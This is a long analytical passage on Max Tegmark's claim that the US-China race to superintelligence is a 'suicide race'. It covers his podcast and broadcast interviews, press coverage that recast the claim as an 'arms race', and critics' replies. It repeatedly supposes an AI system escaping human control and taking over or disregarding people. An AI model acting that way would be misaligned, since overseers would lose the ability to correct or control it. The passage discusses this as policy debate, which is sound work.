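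Deterrence would rely on threats instead of trust. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that a state which sees a rival approaching superintelligence should sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. The idea is that no state will try to build superintelligence if it expects this response. Schmidt had opposed the 2023 pause because it would help China, and Wang had taken out a newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Donald Trump that America must win "the AI War". Yet their March 2025 proposal is meant to keep both countries from building superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* is undecided about the proposal. The threat works only if the other side already believes it. If data centres became secure against hackers, missile strikes would be the only option left.

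### Warning of a race that nobody wants

If self-interest is enough to stop both governments, the race is much less likely to reach its end than the phrase "suicide race" implies. In Lisbon, Tegmark gave the warning together with a prediction that both governments would hold back.

His explanation is that leaders do not yet understand their own interests. In a reply to a reader of *The Hopium Wars*, he blamed a well-funded "disinformation campaign" for the belief that people will probably learn to control AGI in time, and compared that campaign to those for tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol. On this account, the warning and the prediction are compatible, because the warning describes where present beliefs lead and the prediction describes what governments will do once they know better.

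This explanation makes the two statements consistent, but it weakens the premise. It implies that governments will stop only once they understand the danger, and Tegmark cannot say when that will be or whether it will be soon enough. The explanation is also hard to test, because he can attribute any continued racing to misunderstanding. And "disinformation" poorly describes the views of someone like Amodei, who openly fears losing control but thinks it less likely than Tegmark does.

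In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw a similar distinction between the incentives countries have and the incentives they think they have. They worry that a country which races, or talks as if it must, will persuade its rival that stopping is hopeless. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. It took place just as the White House published an AI plan that opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

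Tegmark's phrase has a milder form of the same fault. He wants to warn both governments that reaching superintelligence would be deadly, but he also tells each of them that the other is racing, and on Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence China is not.

The reader had asked Tegmark what the United States should do if strong evidence emerged that China's leaders did want AGI as fast as possible. The reader could see only two options, trying to build AGI first or hoping that China's leaders would change their minds. Tegmark repeated that neither government would want to disempower itself, and did not choose either option.

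## How the claim was used in television, radio and podcast interviews

In spring 2023, soon after his TIME essay, Tegmark gave a long interview to Lever Time, the podcast of a left-wing investigative outlet. The host, David Sirota, had helped create *Don't Look Up*, the film on which Tegmark modelled the essay. When Sirota asked about the benefits of AI, Tegmark promised to get to them but first went through the usual excuses for ignoring the danger, to prepare listeners for them. One of the excuses in The Lever's *The Race To Artificial Super Intelligence* is "a two word argument": "But China".

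Tegmark answered that nobody would care whose AI had got out of control and wiped people out. He said it was a delusion to think someone could build AGI, stop there and conquer the other half of the planet, because the builder would lose control very soon afterwards. This is the whole "suicide race" argument, but he did not use the phrase here, though he had used it in TIME and on Fridman's podcast weeks before. A reader commenting on Madhav's *Summary* of the Fridman episode had found the line "pretty compelling" as a reply to people on Twitter who said America must push ahead or fall behind China.

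### How often the phrase came up

In June 2023 Tegmark appeared with Yoshua Bengio and the digital-rights campaigner Tawana Petty on the left-wing daily news programme Democracy Now! (*Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*). In October 2025 he explained superintelligence to a public-radio audience on The World (*Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*). Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* is the transcript of a late-2025 debate on the podcast Doom Debates. Tegmark also talked to the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, whose outlet, Blaze Media (2025), wrote up the conversation. The write-up is undated but mentions that Beck had already signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute made public in October 2025.

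| Interview | Who raised China | "Suicide race" | Reason given | What the host did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Lever, spring 2023 | Tegmark | Absent | Loss of control, then probable extinction | Went back to the benefits of AI |
| Democracy Now!, June 2023 | The host | The host used it | Tegmark supplied it: everybody could lose | Turned to police robot dogs |
| The World, October 2025 | Nobody | Absent | Loss of control, with no mention of a race between countries | Asked about pulling the plug |
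| Shapira, late 2025 | Tegmark | Tegmark used it | Nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence | Asked Ball about his own fears |
| Blaze Media, late 2025 | Unclear | Tegmark used it | Slavery to a machine, in the outlet's words | Worried about Sam Altman's resources |

Tegmark used the phrase in two of the five interviews, and a host used it in a third. This is a small sample, since by spring 2023 he was already joking that he had given "a gazillion interviews" about the pause letter. Still, it suggests that he did not depend on the phrase, because he explained why people might lose control in interviews where he never used it.

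Tegmark had his own explanation for why the subject seldom came up. In the first part of his conversation with The Lever, he complained that even journalists avoided the "asteroid", meaning superintelligence. He said they wanted to discuss jobs and disinformation, and called the larger danger too speculative and too far off when he raised it. He replied that it might be about two years away. The journalists turned out to be right about the timing, at least, since two and a half years later Tegmark himself told Shapira that it was "highly unlikely" anyone would develop superintelligence that year. But an interview that covers only jobs gives him no occasion to mention a suicide race, because that claim is about losing control of AI.

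The China question also tended to come late. Sirota put Tegmark's full answer in a bonus episode for paying subscribers, while the free episode had only a passing remark that "But China" was the most common response to anyone who wanted to slow down. In April 2025 the journalist Robert Wright talked to Tegmark for about 47 minutes about loss of control and how to interest the national-security community in it. Wright left the question "How afraid of China are leaders really?" for a separate "Overtime" segment, according to the chapter list in NonZero Newsletter (2025). Some listeners would therefore have heard the warning but not the reply to the most obvious objection.

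### One exchange in full

The Doom Debates episode contains the fullest version. Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, had just argued that every general-purpose technology improves itself to some extent, since people use iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers. He added that none of these loops had ever run out of control. Shapira asked Tegmark why he still expected disaster.

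Tegmark replied that there had always been humans in the loop to slow it down. He compared a loop without them to a uranium bomb, in which one atom decays, then two, then four. He then brought up national security himself, because the lobbyists' "But China" was the main argument he heard in Washington against regulating AI.

He called this "baloney" and said people were confusing two races. One is for economic, technological and military dominance, which a country wins by building tools it can control. The other is to be first to release superintelligence "that they don't yet know how to control". He said, "I argue this is a suicide race." He added that the Chinese Communist Party likes control and would never let a company build something with a significant chance of overthrowing it.

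Separating the two races gives a short answer to the China objection, which is that America gains nothing by being first to release something it cannot control. It also lets an American listener keep wanting to beat China. Tegmark had been moving towards this distinction since he proposed tool AI in *The Hopium Wars*.

Tegmark's answer is so neat partly because his description of the race already includes the loss of control. Hardly anyone would defend a race to release something its makers know they cannot control. People who favour racing think their own side will solve the control problem, or solve it well enough, before release. Ball had taken roughly this position a few minutes earlier. He suspected that if a model seemed likely to overthrow the American government, the leading companies would withhold it and call the government.

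Tegmark replied to Ball that the makers of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it either if they had known what it did. This is a better argument than the phrase "suicide race" because it applies to builders who sincerely believe they are in control, but it does not show that they would be wrong. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent, though he later said he had made the figure up on the spot because he found the question unserious. Tegmark said that without regulation the chance of losing control was "definitely over 90%". He cited a paper he had written with three students, which he said had found a 92 per cent failure rate in its most optimistic scenario, though its experiments used only simplified games.

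Tegmark told a story about Elon Musk to show that China would hold back. In his account, Musk warned senior Chinese officials in spring 2023 that if someone in China built superintelligence, it would run the country instead of the party. Tegmark said the officials looked unhappy and that China introduced its first AI regulations within a month. The chronology is doubtful. On 1 June 2023 Tegmark told Democracy Now! that China had already put tougher restrictions on its technology companies than America had, and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms had been in force since March 2022. Musk's warning may well have alarmed the officials, but it cannot have prompted the first rules, which were already in force.

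Shapira then asked Ball which frightened him more, losing the AI race or a tyranny that grew out of too much regulation. Ball chose tyranny. He described a society in which a few people control a tool of violence, a middle class lives off legal privileges and a large underclass has little say, and he thought licensing AI would make this more likely. He said a world dominated by China would be bad, but not his worst case. Nobody asked Ball whether a race to uncontrolled superintelligence would be suicidal, or Tegmark what America should do if China raced anyway.

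At least one listener who agreed with Tegmark about the danger still wanted to know what the other side would do. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, had signed the Statement on Superintelligence and rebroadcast the debate. In his introduction to the episode, *Superintelligence*, he rejected the idea that basic regulation would concede the race to China, and pointed out that the head of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI had also signed the statement. But he admitted that a ban by one country alone would carry "competitive risks that aren't easily hand-waved away".

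### The phrase without its reason

On Democracy Now!, host Nermeen Shaikh brought up the phrase while interviewing Tegmark. She asked about military uses of AI and mentioned a study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that found China was publishing more AI research papers than the United States. She recalled his view that "this" was a suicide race and not an arms race, and asked how Chinese regulations compared with European and American ones.

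She used "this" to refer to military AI and research papers, but the argument applies to neither. A country can publish more papers or fly better drones than its rival without losing control of anything. Tegmark later included today's military AI among the tools he wanted countries to build. Without the premise about losing control, the phrase had become a general warning about competition with China.

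Tegmark restored the premise in his answer. He said policymakers had previously seen AI as a source of power, so everybody wanted it first. Now that experts were openly warning of extinction, people could see that it might "easily end up with everybody just losing" and the machines winning. He argued that this gave the Chinese, American and European governments the same interest, and that nobody would have to persuade China to take precautions. The wording about everybody losing is hedged, like the "probably" in TIME. The other host, Amy Goodman, then moved "from the global to the local" and asked Petty about the robot dogs that New York's police were acquiring.

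If Tegmark had only repeated that it was a suicide race, a listener might have thought he meant that rivalry with China could end in nuclear war, as people used to say of the arms race with the Soviet Union. The usual answer to that fear is deterrence, which is a reason to keep up with China. The listener would also not have known why China might stop. Tegmark's case for Chinese restraint depends on the same premise as his case against winning, so leaving out that premise removes the support for both.

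Beck's outlet, Blaze Media, kept the phrase but gave a different reason for it, explaining that superintelligence is a "suicide race" because humans "will become slaves to a digital master". It attributed only the words "suicide race" to Tegmark. The explanation keeps his essential point that the machine ends up in charge whichever country builds it. But a master needs its slaves, who could hope to survive and one day escape, whereas Tegmark usually expects that a superintelligence would have no use for people at all. He had told Sirota that it would by default give people about as much attention as people give ants, and might clear their cities to make room for computers.

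In November 2024 he told the business channel CNBC that he thought of the contest to build AGI first as a "hopium war", fuelled by "delusional hope that we can control AGI". The interview is in Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), a repost of CNBC's article. "Hopium", a blend of hope and opium, refers to the disputed premise about whether we can control AGI, while "suicide race" states only the outcome. It is also ruder to those who disagree with him, since it describes their estimate of the risk as an addict's delusion.

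Tegmark qualified the claim in longer interviews. When Sirota asked whether superintelligence could ever be safe, Tegmark said yes, but not if someone built it in the next five years, before researchers had solved three problems: getting machines to understand human goals, to adopt them, and to keep them as they became more intelligent. He was "quite hopeful" that a few more years of much greater effort would be enough. This was a more moderate position than he took in November 2024, when he called such intelligence "inherently uncontrollable".

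### Left-wing, business and conservative audiences

Tegmark gave left-wing and conservative audiences much the same reason for not racing, but he blamed different people and talked about China differently.

On The Lever, he mainly blamed corporate competition. He described a monster made partly of machines and partly of companies under commercial pressure. It was gradually escaping democratic control, he said, and would need fewer and fewer humans. In the bonus episode, he called the China argument a "red herring" that lobbyists used cynically because it worked "so excellently on Republicans", and lamented that people were stuck in "pointless geopolitical pissing contests".

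Speaking to Beck, he treated the contest with China as worth winning. He said the two countries would compete for dominance, but not "by doing something that's going to take away the power from both countries". He called the idea that AI is unstoppable a "psy-op", and said that exempting AI companies from safety standards amounted to "corporate welfare". Blaze Media added its own claim that America was back on top thanks to President Trump and did not want to lose control either.

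The Beck interview would have surprised a listener who had heard only the Lever one, but the two were more than two years apart, and in between Tegmark had worked out his plan for tool AI, which allows countries to compete. He gave Shapira's audience the same account of two races. The audience probably influenced his tone and whom he blamed, but he may have described the contest with China differently because his views had changed.

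He knew that people reached the same conclusion for different reasons. He told Shapira that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had signed the Statement on Superintelligence because he considered loss of control a threat to national security. Steve Bannon on the right and Bernie Sanders on the left both disliked the prospect of workers living on handouts. Conservatives call this socialism, while Sanders saw it as a dangerous concentration of company power. Religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity, or because they already had a God and saw no need for Silicon Valley to build another. Only Mullen's reason comes close to the "suicide race" argument, since the others would apply even if the first builder kept perfect control.

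Tegmark stressed safety standards and the potential benefits of AI when he spoke to business audiences. On CNBC's podcast Beyond the Valley, he said that people could have almost everything they were excited about in AI if they insisted on "some basic safety standards" before companies sold powerful systems. In another CNBC interview, he called AI the only industry with no safety standards at all. MIT News excerpted both interviews, and neither quotation mentions China.

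The Epoch Times, a conservative newspaper, interviewed Tegmark for its television channel in June 2025. The newspaper was founded by followers of Falun Gong, a movement banned in China. The interview's title and description, in The Epoch Times' *Max Tegmark on AI Superintelligence* (2025), refer to an "alien species" that would replace people and quote him as saying that researchers are much closer to building such systems than to controlling them. The description includes a question about where the US–China AI race is heading, but none of the eleven chapter titles mentions China.

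Some broadcasters were still asking whether there was any danger. In August 2023 Steve Clemons, host of Al Jazeera's The Bottom Line, interviewed Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about the risks, according to Semafor's *Does artificial intelligence pose a risk to humans?* (2023). About two weeks later he interviewed the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who took the opposite view, in an episode titled "Artificial intelligence is not a threat to humans", according to Semafor's *Jaron Lanier* (2023). For anyone who agrees with Lanier, "suicide race" is a false description. Petty raised a different objection on Democracy Now!, saying that women researchers had warned for years about biased algorithms and false arrests while the mostly white men of the industry ignored them. Tegmark replied that nobody should stop preventing cancer because it distracts from preventing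 strokes, and that quarrels among critics of the industry would only help its lobbyists.

### Sandwiches, medicines and zoos

Tegmark's favourite line to use alongside "suicide race" is that America has more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence. He used it in his opening statement against Ball, and by July 2026 Democracy Now! had turned it into a headline. Like "suicide race", it is short and easy to repeat, but its argument rests on fairness between industries. A restaurant has to pass an inspection before it opens, so a company that might build something far more dangerous should have to pass one too. This argument doesn't require listeners to have an opinion about China or an estimate of p.

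Ball answered that America probably overregulates sandwiches, and that it does best when it regulates the restaurant and not the computers that help to get the ham there. He thought AI was more like the computers. Tegmark asked him to imagine OpenAI across the street from the sandwich shop, legally free to release a superintelligence. Ball said that a company that caused harm through gross negligence would be liable. "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Tegmark asked, and Ball conceded that liability does not help in that case. The sandwich line thus led Ball to concede a point about American law, which a supporter of racing could accept while still fearing that Chinese companies would face no such inspection.

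Tegmark also compares AI with medicines. He told Ball that thalidomide had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, and Blaze Media repeated the figure without the nationality. The true number is far smaller, commonly estimated at about 10,000 worldwide, and there were few cases in America because the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug. The correct history would have supported his argument better, since it shows a regulator preventing a disaster by demanding evidence of safety first.

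On The World, Tegmark relied mostly on animal analogies. He used his zoo comparison and added that a lion cannot control people because it does not understand how a rifle works. When the host, Marco Werman, asked whether anyone could pull the plug, Tegmark compared that to unplugging a heat-seeking missile flying at your aeroplane. These comparisons support the premise about control and would have prepared listeners for the "suicide race" argument, but he did not make it. Anthony Aguirre kept to the same premise in a July 2025 interview, which Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025) presents as a choice between autonomous AI and AI that people can control.

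Werman asked why companies would want to build superintelligence. Tegmark said that their chief executives usually told him in private that it was inevitable, and so dangerous that only they could do it safely. That is the reasoning of someone in a race, and "suicide race" would have been a natural description, but Tegmark didn't use it here. When Werman later asked whether regulation was still possible, Tegmark pointed to human cloning, which the world gave up even though it could have been very profitable. The example shows that people can refuse a profitable technology, but it is less reassuring about competition with China, because few governments feared that a rival would use clones to defeat them.

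## How news reports quoted, paraphrased and softened it

On Democracy Now!, Tegmark could supply the reason that the host's question had left out. He cannot do that in a written report, where a journalist chooses which of his words to quote and what to call the race elsewhere, and an editor may write the headline. The meaning of "suicide race" is easily lost this way because Tegmark's claim is that the contest is a suicide race, not an arms race. A reader who sees only one of the terms may think that they mean much the same thing.

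A few hand-picked articles can show what kinds of change writers made, but not how common each kind was.

### "Arms race" in the headline

During the Lisbon conference of November 2024, Tegmark told a Euronews reporter that "the whole framing is wrong" when people discuss the race between countries. He said the race to build AGI first was "not actually an arms race" but "just a suicide race". The headline of the interview, Davies's *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race between the US and China*, ended with "says AI expert", which attributed the term "arms race" to Tegmark even though he had rejected it.

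Davies writes in her opening sentence that Tegmark warned that any geopolitical AI arms race "would result in" a suicide race. Tegmark describes a single race and argues about where it ends, but Davies describes an arms race that leads to a separate suicide race. In her version, an arms race might be acceptable as long as somebody kept it calm, and the headline expresses the hope that Musk will do so. Tegmark had made a weaker claim about Musk, saying it would make a big difference whether Donald Trump, then president-elect, listened to him or to people who opposed regulation.

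Later in the article, Davies wrote that Tegmark saw an "AI arms race" in addition to the race between companies. But the quotation that follows is about companies: "There's an arms race within the United States between different companies." Tegmark added that national safety standards were the only way to stop it. He said the race between companies was an arms race and the race between countries was not, while Davies's sentence suggests nearly the reverse.

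In other ways, her article is one of the fuller accounts of the claim. She quoted Tegmark comparing loss of control to walking off a cliff and saying that nobody would care about nationality after an extinction. She also explained why he expected each country to regulate its companies for its own sake. Just before his denial, she quoted Trump saying that America had to "take the lead over China". Readers who got that far could see what Tegmark was disputing, but those who saw only the headline would have thought he accepted it.

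### The institute's own "arms race"

Reporters could also have picked up the term "arms race" from the Future of Life Institute. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy, and Tegmark (2024), in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, praised it as a step towards laws "to rein in the AI arms race that is driven by corporate profits". He thanked four senators, including Mike Rounds, who had argued against a pause a year earlier. The statement does not mention China and compares the United States only with Europe, which Tegmark thought was far ahead in making rules for AI.

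He was at least consistent with what he told Davies six months later, since both times he described an arms race between companies. But his own argument gives him little reason to treat companies differently from countries. If whoever builds AGI first loses control of it, OpenAI has no more to gain from finishing first than the United States has. He could reply that companies also compete to sell products that work, and that this race has a real prize. But in May he described companies "locked in an accelerating race to create increasingly powerful and risky systems", and reminded readers that the companies' own leaders had said future AI could cause human extinction.

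The slip is small, and most people use "arms race" for any reckless competition. But Tegmark was asking others to give up the term, so the institute can't easily object when a reporter writes "AI arms race" above an interview with him.

### From warning to forecast

Web Summit headlined its account of Tegmark's stage appearance with the claim that the United States and China "will intervene to halt" the suicide race. Tegmark did predict this, but he began with "I think what will happen is", and he had first warned that whoever got to AGI first would ruin things for everyone. The headline omits "I think", and readers see the claim that governments will stop the race before they learn what is wrong with it, which gives them less reason to demand that governments act.

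The release also changed his account of how the rescue would work. It said he had predicted "a mutual programme of safety standards", then quoted him saying that the two countries would set their standards "independently of each other". A mutual programme needs an agreement between rivals, which his critics say nobody can get, but he was claiming that the two governments could start without one.

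Web Summit also wrote that he did not expect China to start "employing AGI en masse", but he had asked why the Chinese government would let a company build AGI at all. He argued that a single system would be enough for the government to lose power, so using AGI sparingly would not make China safer.

The release is conference publicity rather than journalism, and organisers like a hopeful ending, which Tegmark gave them. He also told Davies that he was "actually quite optimistic" about getting worldwide safety standards, but she put this near the end of her article, after describing the danger.

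### Companies in place of countries

In March 2026 the Indian politician Shashi Tharoor wrote a column for The New Indian Express about how Tegmark's views had changed since his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Tharoor wrote that the speed of recent progress had turned Tegmark's "mindful optimism" into "what he now describes as a 'suicide race'". To explain the phrase, Tharoor wrote that competition "between tech giants" had produced a race to the bottom in safety standards, in which "the incentive to be first outweighs the need to be safe".

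Tegmark had told Davies that the companies were in an arms race and the countries in a suicide race. Tharoor, who chairs the Indian parliament's committee on external affairs, applied the second label to the companies and left out the countries. This is fair in one respect, because Tegmark's argument applies to anyone who builds an uncontrollable machine, whether a company or a government. But Tegmark introduced the phrase to answer people who said "But China!", and readers of Tharoor's column would not learn that.

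The explanation also changes what the phrase means. Tegmark's point was that being first is worth nothing, but the explanation implies that it is worth something and that the trouble is that companies are careless in pursuing it. Tharoor reports the missing premise a few paragraphs later, when he asks how people could control something much cleverer than themselves, but he doesn't connect it to the race.

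### The "race to the bottom" interview

Tharoor's confusion has a precedent in Tegmark's own interviews. On 21 September 2023, six months after the pause letter, The Guardian (2023) reported him as saying that technology executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and so had not halted their work. The headline used the phrase too. The newspaper put it in quotation marks and attributed it to Tegmark, which by convention means the words were his, and the editors built the story around them.

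The words also suited the question he was answering, which was why companies had ignored the letter. The institute's staff had given the same explanation in the spring. The Guardian was therefore reporting what he said about a different problem, not softening "suicide race".

The two phrases lead to different policies, however. Suppose three firms compete for a billion-dollar contract and each skips its safety tests to save time. All three take risks they would rather avoid, but one of them still gets the contract. A law requiring the tests solves the problem, and the race can go on. In a suicide race, the firm that finishes first gets nothing and ruins the other two. Tests would help only if they could make finishing safe, and until someone knows how to do that, the law has to keep all three firms from finishing.

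The phrase "race to the bottom" also leaves the objection about China unanswered. Eric Schmidt warned of a race to the bottom in the same interview in which he said that a pause would benefit China. Those views are compatible, because someone can believe that American firms are cutting corners and still want an American firm to win. That wish would make no sense to someone who believed that the race was suicidal.

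The Decoder then applied the phrase to the whole contest. Its summary of the Guardian interview, *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*, began by saying that, according to Tegmark, the race to create more powerful AI is "a race to the bottom". Tegmark had been explaining why executives did not pause, but The Decoder presented this as his verdict on the race. He had given a much harsher verdict in TIME five months earlier.

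The Decoder quoted a remedy that fits the milder phrase. Tegmark wanted companies to stop making models more powerful "until they can meet agreed-upon safety standards", which assumes that a powerful model might one day meet them. He thinks the same is true of superintelligence in principle, but he expects the wait to be much longer. A reader of the summary could easily imagine a short administrative delay.

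The Guardian interviewed him again in 2025 about calculating the risk of losing control. For background on the race, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* cited the pause letter's description of AI laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race". This is understandable, since the letter was famous and a convenient way to introduce him. But the letter is older than the phrase "suicide race" and is about laboratories, so a reporter who uses it for background will describe the race as he did before he had to answer the question about China.

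### What Futurism kept of the TIME essay

A report can also omit the claim by summarising other parts of its source. Dupré covered the TIME essay for Futurism when it was new, in *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"*. She quoted the comparison with the film, the survey of AI researchers about extinction, Tegmark's complaint that people had responded with "denial, mockery, and resignation", and his reply to those who think that only brains can be intelligent. She left out his reply to those who say "But China!", which contained the suicide race claim.

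Dupré was interested in whether AGI would arrive at all. She wrote that many experts doubted it, and that Tegmark's answer "arguably isn't the most convincing". He had cited a Microsoft study that found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, which she thought read like marketing. She found Yoshua Bengio's warnings more persuasive because he focused on how little anyone understands existing systems. For someone with these doubts, it is premature to ask who would win a race to AGI, which may be why her short article left the question out.

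Dupré did keep one line about the outcome of the race. Near the end she quoted Tegmark saying that humanity is racing towards a cliff and that falling off it "benefits nobody". But if humanity is a single racer, it can simply decide to stop. Tegmark's essay describes two racers, each afraid to stop while the other keeps going. Dupré left out this rivalry, so her readers would have had no reply to the most common objection to slowing down.

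### Coverage of the AGI "Manhattan Project"

On 20 November 2024, Tegmark issued his "suicide race" statement in response to the AGI programme that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had just proposed. This gave reporters an unusually good occasion to mention the claim.

Tong and Martina (2024), in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, covered the proposal for Reuters on 19 November, the day before the institute responded, so they could not include the "suicide race" claim. They quoted no other critic of the AGI plan either. Commissioner Jacob Helberg explained why the plan was needed, and much of the article covered the commission's wish to tax cheap parcels from China. On 21 November, Snider (2024) opened *The New Cold War*, his report for InformationWeek, by saying that the commission wanted AI able to outthink humans "before China can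 win the AI arms race". He wrote the clause as plain description, without quotation marks or attribution, and it rests on the assumption that the first to build such a system wins.

The Washington Times (2024) published its story on 26 November, six days after the statement, and did not mention the institute or its objection. Midway through, it reported other people's fears. Edmon Begoli, who ran an AI security centre at Oak Ridge, a laboratory that began as part of the original Manhattan Project, said that a very capable system "can hurt us because it's misaligned". The article also mentioned that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had warned of rogue AI and extinction. It ended with Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who said that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China built AGI first.

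The story therefore contains most of the premises of Tegmark's argument. Begoli worries about control and Kuiken wants to be first, but nobody in the article asks whether Begoli's worry undermines Kuiken's goal. Begoli could not have raised the question, because the newspaper had interviewed him in April, seven months before the commission reported. Quoting a single sentence from the institute's statement would have connected the two views.

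A month later, AI News' *Manhattan Project 2.0* (2024) described the proposal at length and raised several doubts about whether it would work. The article said that AGI was a hard scientific problem that "may not yield quick results, regardless of funding levels", and that restrictions on technology transfer might damage research networks that had helped both countries. Tegmark, by contrast, feared that the programme would succeed.

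"Suicide race" does appear in an unsigned article about the proposal on a website called Howays, which follows AI News almost point by point. In the summary at the top, "experts warn" of a potential suicide race, though the article names only Tegmark. The heading over the relevant passage includes the phrase "AGI Arms Race". The article then credits Tegmark with a sentence about "empowering educators with cutting-edge AI tools", which obviously comes from another story. The article is worthless as a source of information, but it shows that a writer can borrow the phrase with very little of the argument.

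A different objection to an AGI Manhattan Project did better in the press than Tegmark's. When Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported their warning that treating "the global AI arms race like the Manhattan Project could backfire". Two of the three were well-known businessmen whom readers would have expected to favour the project, which was enough to make their objection news. It was also easier to report than Tegmark's, which has to begin by denying that there is anything to win. The three argued that rivals would retaliate, as rivals in an arms race do, so Fortune could explain their objection without first persuading readers to think about the race differently.

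Some 2026 headlines presented the race as the danger without using Tegmark's phrase. Axios' *First look* (2026) announced a "new warning" that called for "slowing race to superintelligence", and later in the year Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* went further. Neither headline calls it an arms race. The warning that Axios reported came from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. A call to slow the race leaves open the possibility that it ends well, so people who accept only part of Tegmark's argument can support it, which may be why it makes an easier headline.

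### Counting the frames

Some researchers have counted how often news articles describe AI as a race, and others how often they describe it as a catastrophe. The best count of race language predates Tegmark's claim. For *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles that American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. They looked for four ways of describing AI in the 125,567 articles that mentioned it.

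| Frame | Examples of search terms | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | arms race, rivalry, Sputnik | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | mass joblessness, jobs eliminated | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI revolution, golden opportunity | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | autonomous weapons, existential risk | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

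Competition was the most common of the four frames, used about as often in 2020 as the other three combined. Imbrie and colleagues worried that general newspapers were settling on this frame, which could make international cooperation on safety harder. But more than 95 per cent of the articles used none of the four, and many just reported company finances.

Over a fifth of the uses of the Competition frame came from PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, so some of the talk of a race came from the companies competing in it. The frame also covers rivalry between firms, so the figures don't measure how often journalists meant a race between the United States and China.

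The search method used by Imbrie and colleagues would have trouble classifying Tegmark's claim. It counted an article as Competition if "AI" appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race". Davies's headline would correctly qualify, but so would the title of Katja Grace's essay in TIME, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, which rejects the comparison. The search also put "existential risk" and "threat to humanity" under Killer Robots, together with autonomous weapons, so it had no separate category for a machine that escapes everyone's control.

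*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found a "massive increase" in articles about AI after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, so the older figures are of little use for understanding coverage during Tegmark's campaign. It also found more mentions of government agencies and people in leading positions. That probably helped both sides of the argument about China, since officials and chief executives supply most of the quotations about winning, and chief executives had also signed the warning about extinction.

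Catastrophe still takes up a modest part of the coverage. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to list every negative effect of AI that the articles reported. It listed 47,731, from 16,312 articles. They sorted these effects into six groups. Societal risks were by far the largest group, and existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental ones. Paywalls and dead links kept them from collecting almost three-quarters of the articles they had wanted, and the missing newspapers may cover AI differently. The ranking still fits Tegmark's complaint that journalists preferred to ask him about jobs and disinformation.

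*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the amount of coverage differed between countries for every kind of AI risk except privacy and security. According to *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), North American news is more cautious about AI than news elsewhere. But general caution about AI is compatible with wanting to beat China, as the Washington Times story shows.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes another study, which followed three newspapers and found that all of them often compared AI to nuclear weapons. The comparison could help Tegmark if readers think of a nuclear war, or his critics if readers think of two superpowers that built the bomb and survived.

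Nobody seems to have measured how the press reports the claim itself. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large studies of how people talk about AI are still few, and cites one that sorted AI news into four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate social risks and a balance of risks. An accurate report of Tegmark's argument would have to cover both rivalry between countries and loss of control. The four narratives leave out the rivalry, and Imbrie and colleagues' scheme, which includes it, leaves out loss of control. To find out how often the press reports the argument accurately, a researcher would have to check who each article says is racing, what it says the winner would gain, and whether it mentions that the winner might lose control.

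## How commentators dismissed it, and the replies

Hardly any of the commentators who dismissed warnings like Tegmark's tried to argue that the first country to build superintelligence would gain from it, which is what a direct answer to his claim would require. Most either denied that anyone would build superintelligence soon or questioned the motives of those who warn about it. Critics who discussed China usually assumed that the winner of the race would benefit. Many commentators were writing about extinction warnings in general, or about Senator Bernie Sanders, who campaigned for a treaty with China in 2026, so their criticism applies to the "suicide race" claim only indirectly.

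### Speculation

Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (March 2024), which ran with a photograph of Tegmark, began by reminding readers that imagining something terrible "does not mean it will happen". That is true, but it applies equally to the case for racing, which rests on imagining Chinese world domination.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, supported the objection by citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also discounted the tests that companies use to show progress, such as the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, because they measure only a narrow ability to answer closed questions. If the researchers are right, AGI is not in sight, and it hardly matters yet who would win the race. The objection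 denies one of Tegmark's premises but does not address his account of the payoffs.

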